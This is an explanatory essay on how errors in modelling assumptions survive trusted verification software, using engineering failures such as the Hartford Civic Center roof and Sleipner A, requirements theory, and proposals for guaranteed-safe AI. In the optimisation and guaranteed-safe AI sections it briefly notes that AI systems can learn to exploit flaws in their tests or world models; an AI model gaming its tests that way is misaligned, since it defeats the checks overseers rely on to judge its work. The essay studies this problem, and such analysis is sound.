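# Modelling errors behind trusted verification software, from engineering failures to the checking of AI

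## What a checked calculation does and does not establish

Engineers, programmers and mathematicians use software to check work that would take too long to check by hand. A structural engineer runs a program to find the forces in a roof, a mathematician has a computer check every step of a proof, and an AI developer scores thousands of answers with an automatic test. The software works only from what someone has written down for it, whether that is a description of the roof, a precise statement of the theorem, or a rule for what counts as a correct answer. If the description of the roof leaves out the weight of snow, the program can correctly calculate the forces from the loads it was given, and the roof can still collapse.

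Engineers have warned for decades against trusting verification software too much. Some warn that once people stop doubting the calculations, mistakes accumulate in the descriptions the software is given. Testing this claim requires distinguishing errors in the descriptions from errors in the calculations.

### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

A model is a simplified description of a structure, system or environment, used for a calculation or proof. (A trained neural network is also called a model, but that is a different use of the word.) A modelling assumption is anything taken as given in building the model, such as the supports under a beam, the loads on it, how its steel behaves, the units of the numbers or the meaning of a written requirement. A computation error is a mistake in carrying out the calculation or proof on a given model.

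Verification checks that a calculation or program follows its model correctly, while validation checks that the model fits the real world and the real purpose. Engineers remember verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, an article on simulating fluid flow, credits these phrases to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm and a 1990 paper by F. G. Blottner on hypersonic flow. Software engineers similarly ask whether they are building the product right and whether they are building the right product.

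Roache gives an example of a pure modelling error. Some flow programs treat air as incompressible, which is reasonable at low speeds. A user who applies one to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20 will get a useless answer, even though the program solves its equations correctly. Roache blames the model alone, not the code. His definition of the model is broad and includes the data that the user enters, such as the geometry, and the boundary conditions, which are the assumptions made at the model's edges (for instance, whether the end of a beam can rotate).

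Current professional teaching, such as *Verification and Validation* from NAFEMS, the international association for engineering simulation, divides verification into two parts. The vendor tests that the program implements its equations correctly, and the user then estimates the numerical error in each simulation. Roache stressed the second part because users skipped it. Passing every test does not show how large a program's error will be on a new problem, so the user has to repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids and check whether the answer converges.

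Validation is harder to do in advance. Roache argued that nobody can validate a program, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers took a similar position in its 2006 guide for solid mechanics, which *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) summarises: verification must come first, and validation holds only for one model and one intended use. The order matters because a calculation with unknown numerical error might agree with an experiment only because one mistake cancels another. A software company can do much of the verification once for all its customers, but it cannot validate models that those customers have yet to build.

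### Finite element analysis

Most structural analysis today uses the finite element method. As the Open University's *Introduction to finite element analysis* explains, the user divides the structure into a mesh of many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. For each element, the program sets up simple equations relating forces to movements, much like the rule for a spring, where force equals stiffness times stretch. It then combines them into one large system, [K]{δ} = {F}, where K is the stiffness of the whole structure, F the forces at the nodes and δ the unknown movements. A model can easily have 250,000 such equations. The program solves them for the movements, from which it calculates the strains and then the stresses.

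The solver, the part of the program that does this last job, takes K and F as given. Everything the user entered to produce them is a modelling assumption, and the solver can detect only the crudest mistakes in those assumptions.

| What the user enters | What the software can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry: dimensions, and which parts join | Gaps, clashes and badly shaped elements | A wrong dimension, or a joint that the builder will make differently |
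| Material properties | A missing value | Steel or soil that behaves differently from the values entered |
| Supports | Too few supports to hold the structure still | Supports of the wrong kind |
| Loads | A missing or unreadable entry | A force that the user forgot, or typed in the wrong units |
| Type of analysis | Settings that do not fit together | A simplification that does not suit this structure |

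Engineers check a design against load cases, each of which is a combination of forces, such as a full covering of snow with wind from the west. The program analyses only the load cases the user lists. The user also chooses the mesh, but can detect a poor one by making it finer and seeing whether the answer changes. There is no such routine check for the supports. According to the Open University course, loads and restraints are often the hardest inputs to represent accurately, and they have a large influence on the result.

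The same course gives a rule of thumb that a good finite element model is about 95% accurate. That figure measures agreement with the equations, which rest on an idealised theory and assumed material properties. It does not account for any difference between those assumptions and the actual structure.

### A beam with the wrong ends

A single 10 m beam carrying 20 kilonewtons (kN), or roughly two tonnes, per metre is enough to show how large the gap can be. Engineers measure how hard a load bends a beam by the bending moment, which is a force multiplied by its distance, in kilonewton-metres (kNm). The beam has to be stronger where the moment is larger.

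Suppose first that the beam rests on two walls and its ends are free to rotate. The total load is 200 kN, so each wall pushes up with 100 kN. On the left half of the beam, the wall's push acts 5 m from the middle and contributes 100 × 5 = 500 kNm. The load on that half is also 100 kN, but it acts on average 2.5 m from the middle and subtracts 250 kNm. The moment at midspan is therefore 250 kNm. The general formula is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length.

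If the supports instead hold the ends so that they cannot rotate, each support bends the beam the opposite way with a moment of wL²/12, or 167 kNm. This reduces the moment at the middle to wL²/24, or 83 kNm.

| | Ends free to rotate | Ends rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Upward force at each support | 100 kN | 100 kN |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 167 kNm |
| Moment at midspan | 250 kNm | 83 kNm |
| Sag at midspan, for the same beam | 5 units | 1 unit |

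If the real ends can rotate but the engineer models them as rigid, the program returns 83 kNm, which is the exact answer for the modelled beam. A finer mesh will give the same result, and so will another company's program working from the same assumptions. The model also passes a common check, that the forces at the supports add up to the load, because they total 200 kN whether the ends are rigid or can rotate. A design based on this result gives the middle of the beam a third of the strength it needs. Safety factors for steel and reinforced concrete usually amount to less than two, which is too small to absorb an error of a factor of three.

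The opposite mistake can also cause damage. An engineer who assumes free ends where the real ones are rigid will make the middle stronger than necessary and leave the ends with no allowance for the 167 kNm moment there, which can crack a concrete beam along its top near the ends. Real connections mostly fall somewhere between the two ideals, so the engineer has to judge each joint individually. Information from outside the model would expose a wrong assumption of rigid ends, such as a drawing of the connection or a load test in which the beam sags about five times as far as the calculation predicted.

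### Specifications, proofs and graders

In software, the specification takes the place of the structural model. It states precisely what a program, proof or system must satisfy. Suppose someone writes a specification for a sorting program that requires the output to be in ascending order, but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would meet this specification, and a correct proof could show that it does.

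A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean is the one most popular with mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way by hand is possible in theory, but it generally takes too many steps.

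In Lean, one small program called the kernel checks proofs. Users and AI systems can build a proof with helper programs that are complicated and unreliable because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the kernel still checks the result and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs found in the kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers, and with checkers that have themselves been proved correct. Computation errors of this kind are rare and becoming rarer.

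None of that shows whether the statement is the one its author intended, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states explicitly that Lean cannot establish this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

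Someone would notice that slip quickly, since nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If the author had used positive numbers but accidentally restricted n to multiples of four, the result would be a much easier theorem, which follows from the n = 4 case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. The kernel would accept a proof of it whatever the author had named the file. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified separately that experts had vetted the statement and that several programs had checked the proof.

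The trusted base of a verification result is everything the result relies on that has not been checked. For example, seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware, not the kernel of a proof assistant) with a machine-checked proof that it behaves as specified. According to seL4's developers, the proofs assume that the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware work correctly, among other things. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on supported types of processor, which shrinks the trusted base. In Lean, the strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference still leaves a handful of assumptions. Most concern software or logic, such as the assumption that no bug is common to all the checkers. Another is that no human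 made an error in writing the statement, and adding checkers does not reduce that risk.

A grader, which may be an automated test or a second AI model, often decides whether an AI system's output passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents. If a task asks for a script without naming a location, and the test looks for the script in one particular place, an agent can do the work correctly and still fail. The test runs correctly but enforces a requirement that the task never mentioned. Such assumptions are harder to spot in a grader than in a proof assistant, because an expert can read a Lean statement separately from its proof, while the full specification behind a grader may exist only in the test's code.

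### The claim and its two readings

The claim that errors collect in the modelling assumptions once people trust the verification software can mean two different things.

The share effect is the rise in modelling errors as a fraction of the remaining errors when software removes computation errors. For example, if an office's finished designs contain 60 computation errors and 40 modelling errors a year, and new software eliminates the computation errors, the modelling share rises from 40% to 100%, even though the engineers make no more modelling errors than before.

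In the growth effect, the number of modelling errors rises because people who trust the software do fewer other checks. In the same office, the 40 modelling errors might become 55 because nobody now does the rough hand calculation that used to catch the other 15.

Roache's article contains early forms of both the share effect and the growth effect. He listed five places where errors enter when people test a flow program on a standard problem: the code, its instructions, the setting up of the problem, the coding of the test case and the interpretation of the results. Verifying the code removes errors in the code itself and, if done thoroughly, in its instructions. Errors in the other three places remain possible in every new application, and the equations may also not suit the problem. This is the share effect in outline. He also complained that buyers of commercial programs often expect a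 "really good code" to spare them their "homework". This is closer to the growth effect, though by homework he meant testing on finer grids, which checks the numbers rather than the model.

Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering*, argued more directly that modelling errors were becoming more common. They wrote that programs had become easier to use, so a wider range of people felt confident using them, without necessarily understanding the analysis or the physics as an expert would. They called it obvious that uncritical reliance on such software harms safety. They based their argument on their judgement as experienced engineers and on examples of failures, and did not measure whether modelling errors had increased.

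If only the share effect occurs, trusted software is a plain gain, and the remaining effort should move to the assumptions. If the growth effect also occurs, some of that gain is lost. In the office above, the total would fall from 100 errors to 55 instead of 40. By this count, the software would have left the office worse off only if modelling errors had exceeded 100 a year.

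## Why better checking leaves errors in the assumptions

The calculation for the beam with the wrong ends was correct. A short formula from software engineering explains why no amount of checking would have caught the mistake, and the formula applies to any machine that acts on the world.

### The requirements formula

The software engineer Michael Jackson and his colleagues separated three kinds of statement that programmers tended to run together. As Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines it, a requirement (R) is something the customer wants to be true in the world, such as a lift stopping level with the floor. World assertions (W) describe how the world behaves whatever the software does. A specification (S) states what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world, through the switches it controls and the sensors it reads. The three should fit together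 like this:

W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that anyone can deduce R from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson's 1997 paper has E, for environment, where other versions have W.)

Jackson's lift has a sensor that turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. Once the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. Both facts belong to W. If S requires the machine to switch off the motor when the sensor turns on, it follows that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car rises 14 inches after the motor stops, it will stop nearly 6 inches too high, enough to trip passengers. The software still meets S and the deduction is still valid, but it relies on the 8-inch figure in W, which is no longer true.

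A proof checker takes W, the assumptions about the world, as given, so a false assumption cannot make it reject a valid proof. False assumptions can make proofs easier, because adding a premise never invalidates a deduction and may supply a missing step. If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* therefore adds to the formula the condition that all the statements be consistent. This condition rules out contradictions, but a consistent description of the world can still be wrong.

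Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a controller that should release a car's handbrake exactly when the driver wants to set off. Software cannot observe what a driver wants, so the engineer relies on a chain of assumptions: the driver wants to set off if and only if they press the accelerator; the pedal is down if and only if the engine speed is rising; and the engine speed is rising if and only if a certain variable reads "up". The specification therefore tells the controller to release the brake when the variable reads "up". Every step of the deduction is valid, but the second assumption is false because switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. Even a bug-free controller will therefore release the handbrake when a waiting driver switches on the air conditioning.

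He also recalls an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on a film of water.

In 1989 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed that the specification should act as a "firewall" between the mathematical problem of whether a program meets it and the question of whether anyone would want such a program, which he left to psychology and experiment. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson replies that this separation fails for systems such as radiotherapy machines, where the software and the physical equipment affect each other at every step. He thinks most software failures have causes other than a program's failure to meet a formal specification, but he gives no count.

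### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals bouncing off the rising moon.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses this incident to ask what proving the warning system's software correct would have achieved. Designers first form a model of the part of the world the system will deal with, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A correctness proof compares the program with the specification. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from both, and the proof would still have succeeded. Simulated attacks would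 not have revealed the omission either, because a simulation runs on the same model.

Smith gives a smaller example in which the model is only arithmetic. A specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1, and the new version returns −1 and −14. Smith proposed that computer scientists use the term "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" for such proofs, since the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree.

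### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause. People can learn what it does only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

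The article caused an uproar. Mark Ardis and nine other computer scientists called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer answered that leading figures such as Tony Hoare had promised exactly that. He denied having called verification useless, but said people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program performs. This last point concerns how people behave once they have a proof. The growth effect depends on that behaviour, but neither side offered any evidence about it.

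Other critics argued about the size of the gap between mathematics and machines, and the logician Jon Barwise summarised their replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) held that electronic logic gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that Fetzer's objection hardly matters in practice. Dobson and Randell regarded a proof only as evidence that certain kinds of error are impossible.

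Barwise thought that both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification". Fetzer's gap exists wherever people apply mathematics, and they still predict orbits despite it. Models of computers are better than most, because people design computers to behave predictably. It is harder to model the place where the computer will work and the people who will use it, including their beliefs about the program and their skill with a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with that.

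The claim that verification is always impossible was still under discussion when Ladkin (2019) offered a refutation a few lines long in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is true of everything, a one-step proof establishes that any real program running on any real machine satisfies it. This defeats the claim, but only with a specification that places no requirements on the program.

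Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, was one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had said this almost word for word in 1985. Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee physical behaviour, but he directed his argument at the hardware, the part of W that engineers know best.

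### Models of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that it is impossible to verify or validate models of natural systems. The dispute is partly about words, because they use "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true. They accept that a model's mathematical parts may be verifiable in the engineers' narrower sense.

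The rest of their argument is about W. A mathematical proof is a closed system because its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere, whereas a groundwater model is open. It requires values for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be metres or kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale and at a few places. When the model disagrees with observations, modellers often cannot tell which assumption is wrong.

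Agreement between a model's output and the record can mislead modellers more than a mismatch can. Different models can produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel each other out without leaving any sign. Modellers also adjust the unknown quantities until the output matches the record. Some hold back part of the data for a later test, but they almost always have to adjust the model again at that stage, so the test data is used for tuning too. A small error in the inputs may have no effect over the decades covered by records but a large effect over the lifetime of a nuclear waste store.

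Oreskes and colleagues still accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and that the more numerous and varied the observations are, the less likely it is that the model is flawed. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that published authors disagreed about validation. Some considered it essential, others considered it impossible, and others thought that a model could only be invalidated. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, took a position closer to engineering practice, arguing that people can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

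I would expect the size of that bottleneck to vary a great deal, and "impossible" seems too strong for ordinary engineering.

Some modelling assumptions are easier to test than others. An engineer can load a beam and measure its sag before anyone stands under it, but nobody can watch a waste store for ten thousand years. Assumptions are also better tested in what Jackson, borrowing from the historian Walter Vincenti, calls "normal design", in which engineers keep building the same kind of device and know from the outset how it works. Their experience with each device tests the assumptions behind the next one. Modelling errors should therefore be more common in unfamiliar structures and systems, where the assumptions have not been tested in this way.

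### How much a flawed argument adds to a small risk

Safety reports often give a calculated probability of failure, such as one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(fail) = P(fail | A) P(A) + P(fail | not A) P(not A)

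Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 1,000,000, the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of failure if it is flawed is 10%. Then:

P(fail) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000101

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk of 1 in a million. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Redesigning the system until the calculated risk is 1 in a billion would reduce the total by only about 1%.

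A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The 10% is only illustrative, because it is hard to estimate how likely a failure is when the argument against it is flawed in some unknown way.

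They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C).

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Checking software raises P(C) and leaves the other two alone. If computation errors account for 60% of the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a perfect checker reduces that chance to 0.4 in 1,000. The total risk falls to about 1 in 24,000. That is a real gain, but the risk is still around 40 times the figure in the report. (Ord and colleagues treat a mix-up of units as a calculation error. Under the definitions given earlier it is a modelling error, so the split depends partly on where one draws the line.)

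When the calculated risk is one in a million, doubt about the argument behind it is likely to raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. For a moderate risk, doubt could just as well lower the estimate.

If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one in a million cases, and the total risk drops to about 1.1 in a million. Another company's program run on the same model would not count as independent.

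### The two effects in numbers

The formula explains the share effect, but it doesn't show whether the growth effect occurs. In the earlier example, the office's finished designs contain 60 computation errors and 40 modelling errors a year. Suppose its engineers make 80 modelling errors a year, and rough hand checks catch half of them. The office then buys a checker that removes 57 of the 60 computation errors.

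| | Computation errors | Modelling errors | Total | Modelling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checker | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| With the checker, hand checks kept | 3 | 40 | 43 | 93% |
| With the checker, hand checks dropped | 3 | 80 | 83 | 96% |

The middle row shows the share effect alone. The bottom row adds the growth effect, with twice as many modelling errors, but their share of the remaining errors hardly changes. A survey that finds nearly all remaining errors in the assumptions therefore doesn't show whether modelling errors have increased. Only a count of modelling errors before and after checking improved, for a similar amount of work, could show that.

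The total still falls from 100 to 83 when the office drops its hand checks. It would rise only if those checks had been catching more than about 59% of modelling errors. But this total weights all errors equally. If a modelling error does 1.5 times as much harm as a computation error, the yearly harm rises from 120 units (60 + 40 × 1.5) to 123 (3 + 80 × 1.5), and the office ends up slightly worse off with fewer errors.

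### Writing the assumptions down

Formal verification may also reduce modelling errors, because it forces people to state their assumptions. Smith, despite his criticism, agreed. He thought that many simple bugs come from a vague idea of the model, and that people often discover them while attempting a proof, even though the finished proof would not have identified them. Jackson likewise valued a written description of the world because writing one requires engineers to study their subject and talk to people who know it.

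van Lamsweerde describes a systematic way of doing this, called obstacle analysis. The engineer takes each assumption, supposes that it is false, and looks for anything that could make it so. For the handbrake, that means asking how the engine speed could rise with nobody touching the pedal. Someone who knows cars will think of the air conditioning, and the engineer can then add an exception or give the driver a button. In the office above, if this kind of work exposed half of the 80 modelling errors, it would fully make up for the lost hand checks.

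This is a good argument, but it depends on who writes the specification. A failed proof reveals that the program and the specification disagree. If one person writes both with the same misconception, the two will agree and the proof won't reveal it. Obstacle analysis also needs somebody who knows about the obstacle. At Thule, someone would have had to ask what else in the sky reflects radar. An engineer who accepts a specification from a colleague or a program hasn't done the thinking that writing it requires.

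### Searching for the model's mistakes

The modelling errors discussed so far have been accidents that might or might not affect a design. An optimiser, software that searches many designs for the one with the best score, changes how likely they are to do so.

Topology optimisation is a well-known case. The engineer marks out a region, divides it into small square elements and fixes the amount of material. The program then calculates which squares to fill to make the structure as stiff as possible. Early versions often produced checkerboard patches of solid and empty squares. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so a real structure built this way would be weak. But simple four-cornered elements share a node at each corner and deform too crudely to represent how easily such a joint would bend, so the calculated stiffness is far too high. In 1995 Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund traced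 the checkerboards to this error, which led the program to fill the region with the pattern whose stiffness it overestimated most.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 shapes with true stiffnesses between 80 and 100, and the model overstates the stiffness of ten of them by 30%. A designer who picks at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one of the ten. But even the weakest of the ten scores at least 104 (80 × 1.3), which is higher than any shape the model scores correctly, so a search for the highest score will always choose one of them.

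The checkerboard is a numerical error, and analysing the finished shape on a finer mesh would expose it. Engineers now prevent it with better elements or with filters that smooth out the pattern. Optimisation also favours designs that exploit errors in modelling assumptions, which a finer mesh would not expose. If the engineer leaves out the load case for wind from the side, an optimiser will remove any material that only resists side wind, because that material does nothing in the model. A human designer who forgot the wind might still have included some bracing out of habit. AI systems that learn to exploit their tests do something similar to the optimiser.

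### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to base AI safety on this kind of proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, and a safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

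In the requirements formula, the world model is W, the AI system's behaviour is S, and the safety specification is R, despite its name. The verifier checks that R follows from W and S. The points above about W therefore apply to the world model. With the earlier 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and 10% chance that a flaw causes harm, a certified risk of 1 in a million again becomes about 1 in 10,000.

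Andrew Dickson made the objection at length in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that formal verification works on systems of symbols with completely stated rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack such rules. Even if they had them, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions of a real situation accurately enough to prove much about what an AI system would do in it.

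The framework partly addresses this problem. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model needs only as much detail as the safety specification and intended use require, and it should be conservative where feasible. A conservative model of Jackson's lift would let the car rise anywhere between 6 and 15 inches after the motor stops, and the verifier would reject any controller that was unsafe within that range. The framework also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that a guarantee need not depend on a single description.

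These answers work well for quantities known to be uncertain, but less well for things nobody has thought of. At Thule, a wide range of values for every variable would still not have included the moon. Ord and colleagues point out more generally that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but never fully for the possibility that it is itself flawed. A capable AI system is also a kind of optimiser, so if developers train or select it to score well against a world model, it may end up relying on the model's errors. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a relevant flaw would then be too low.

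Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against guarantees about open-ended activity among people, and much weaker for a machine with a narrow job in surroundings that engineers already understand. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to try to put the approach into practice. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a different way of dealing with a faulty W. Its agents would learn their world models from experience, in a form that can be formally analysed, and keep correcting them as they meet new situations. That would help with errors that emerge gradually, but would offer less protection where the first mistake is disastrous.

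### Four predictions

The theory leads to four predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. **In well-verified systems, most of the remaining errors will be in the specifications and at the interfaces with unverified parts.** Finding many errors inside the verified code would count against this. Confirming it would support the share effect but say nothing about growth.
2. **The total number of errors will fall when an organisation adopts reliable checking software.** If the total rose for the same amount and difficulty of work, the growth effect would be larger than in the office example.
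3. **Modelling errors will increase where people drop other checks, and not where they keep them.** Testing this requires a comparison between groups that differ in what they check, because a high modelling share fits both cases.
4. **Optimisers will find gaps in a model more often than chance would.** Researchers can test this by taking designs that an optimiser chose and designs picked at random, and comparing how far each group falls short of its calculated performance in reality.

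## Structural and ground failures: supports, materials and load cases

After a collapse, investigators can compare the engineers' calculations with the structure as built. Three collapses and one emergency repair have become standard teaching cases. They involve a missing support, soil weaker than the model assumed, a load case the designers left out and a mesh that was too coarse. In all four, something besides the model also went wrong.

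### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, measured 91 by 110 m and rested on only four pylons. It was a space frame, made of two grids of steel bars, one above the other, joined by diagonal bars. Early on 18 January 1978, in the heaviest snowstorm since the arena opened, the middle of the roof fell 25 m to the floor. The building was empty, but about 5,000 people had watched basketball there a few hours earlier.

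The engineers had proposed an unusual design to save money, and relied on a computer analysis to show that it was safe. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes that analysis using the report of Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city. The model included the top layer, the bottom layer and the main diagonals, but left out the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some of the posts carrying the roof stood on the middle of a bar and bent it.

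The smaller bars mattered because the top layer was in compression, and a long, thin bar in compression fails by buckling sideways. In theory, it buckles at a load of

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and L is the length between braces. The designers counted on a brace halfway along each 9.14 m bar, which would make L 4.57 m. But along the edges of the roof the bracing bars lay in the same plane as the bar they were bracing, so they held it in one direction only. In the other direction L was the full 9.14 m. Doubling L cuts the buckling load to a quarter.

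The joints weakened the bracing further. The designers had assumed that the diagonals would hold the top bars rigidly, but in the finished roof the diagonals joined some distance below the top bars, and the connection between them could flex. The investigators called the result a "spring brace".

They calculated that the top bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%, those along the north and south edges by 213%, and some interior bars by 72%. The designers had also estimated the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot, when it was 23. On the night of the collapse the roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to bear.

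There were several warnings. While the frame was still on the ground, the inspection agency told the engineers that parts of it were sagging too much. After the contractors jacked it into place, they measured a sag twice as large as the computer had predicted. In an ordinary linear analysis, sag grows in proportion to load, so the underestimated weight would explain a sag only about 28% larger than predicted. The designers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. When the panels around the roof's edge would not fit, the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or take responsibility for the delay, and the subcontractor altered the supports. The following year, a member of the public complained about the visible sag, and the engineers again said that the roof was safe.

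Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the growth effect, since the engineers used the computer's result as a reason not to investigate. In a 2015 article republished by Engineers Ireland, the forensic engineer Sean Brady suggests that they did so because the designers had persuaded the city to buy the program by promising half a million dollars in construction savings, and doubting its output would have meant doubting the purchase. This is plausible, but Brady is inferring the designers' motives and quotes no evidence from them.

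There were construction errors as well as errors in the model. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* lists the missing braces, misplaced diagonals and steel of the wrong strength. The construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work. Hartford normally required an independent review of large private projects, but this building belonged to the city and never had one.

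Investigators also disagreed about how the collapse began. Loomis, Loomis and Loomis concluded that the bars, which had a cross-shaped section, most probably failed by twisting. The firm calculated that 12 to 15 pounds per square foot of snow would have been enough, and the storm left 14 to 19. A twisting failure would still involve a modelling error, because the designers had apparently chosen the cross shape assuming that bending and twisting would be negligible. A consultant working for the architect's insurer instead blamed a faulty weld between the scoreboard and the roof, which would not have been a modelling error. The parties settled out of court, so no judge decided between these accounts.

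### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform designed to stand on a concrete base 110 m high. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall cracked. The pumps could not keep up with the water, and the base sank within about 18 minutes and broke apart. The total loss was about $700 million.

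All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a history of a similar platform, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas*, published soon after the accident. Bad.Technology's *Sleipner A* reports one death but gives no traceable source.

The crack was in a tricell, a small triangular space where the walls between neighbouring cells met. Tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater as the base went down, and the water pushed outwards on their walls. The most dangerous force was the shear at each end of a wall, which tends to slide the wall past the joint that holds it.

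The designers had divided the whole base into 23,000 finite elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that an investigation by Statoil, the field's Norwegian operator, found that the shear forces from this analysis were only 53% of the correct values in the area that failed.

An engineer could have found the correct value in a few minutes. Water presses evenly along the wall, and the two ends are alike, so each end carries half the load. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) gives a simplified version in which a 5 m wall under one unit of pressure has a shear of 2.5 units at each end. This shear is the same whether the ends are rigid or free to rotate, as was the 100 kN at each end of the beam in the earlier example.

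NAFEMS then analysed the same joint with finite elements. With a coarse mesh, the shear force calculated from the stresses on one side of the critical section was in the wrong direction. With the finest mesh, the results still differed by about 20% depending on where the engineer took the stresses. Yet the forces at the nodes gave the exact shear even on the coarsest mesh. A user could therefore take a badly wrong shear force from a program that was working properly, even though its output also contained the correct value.

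Sleipner is therefore only a partial example of the claim that errors are concentrated in modelling assumptions. Choosing a mesh is part of building the model, but the resulting error is numerical, and the finer-mesh check that Roache accused users of skipping would have exposed it. The 53% figure is evidence of poor verification rather than of a false model whose calculations were well verified.

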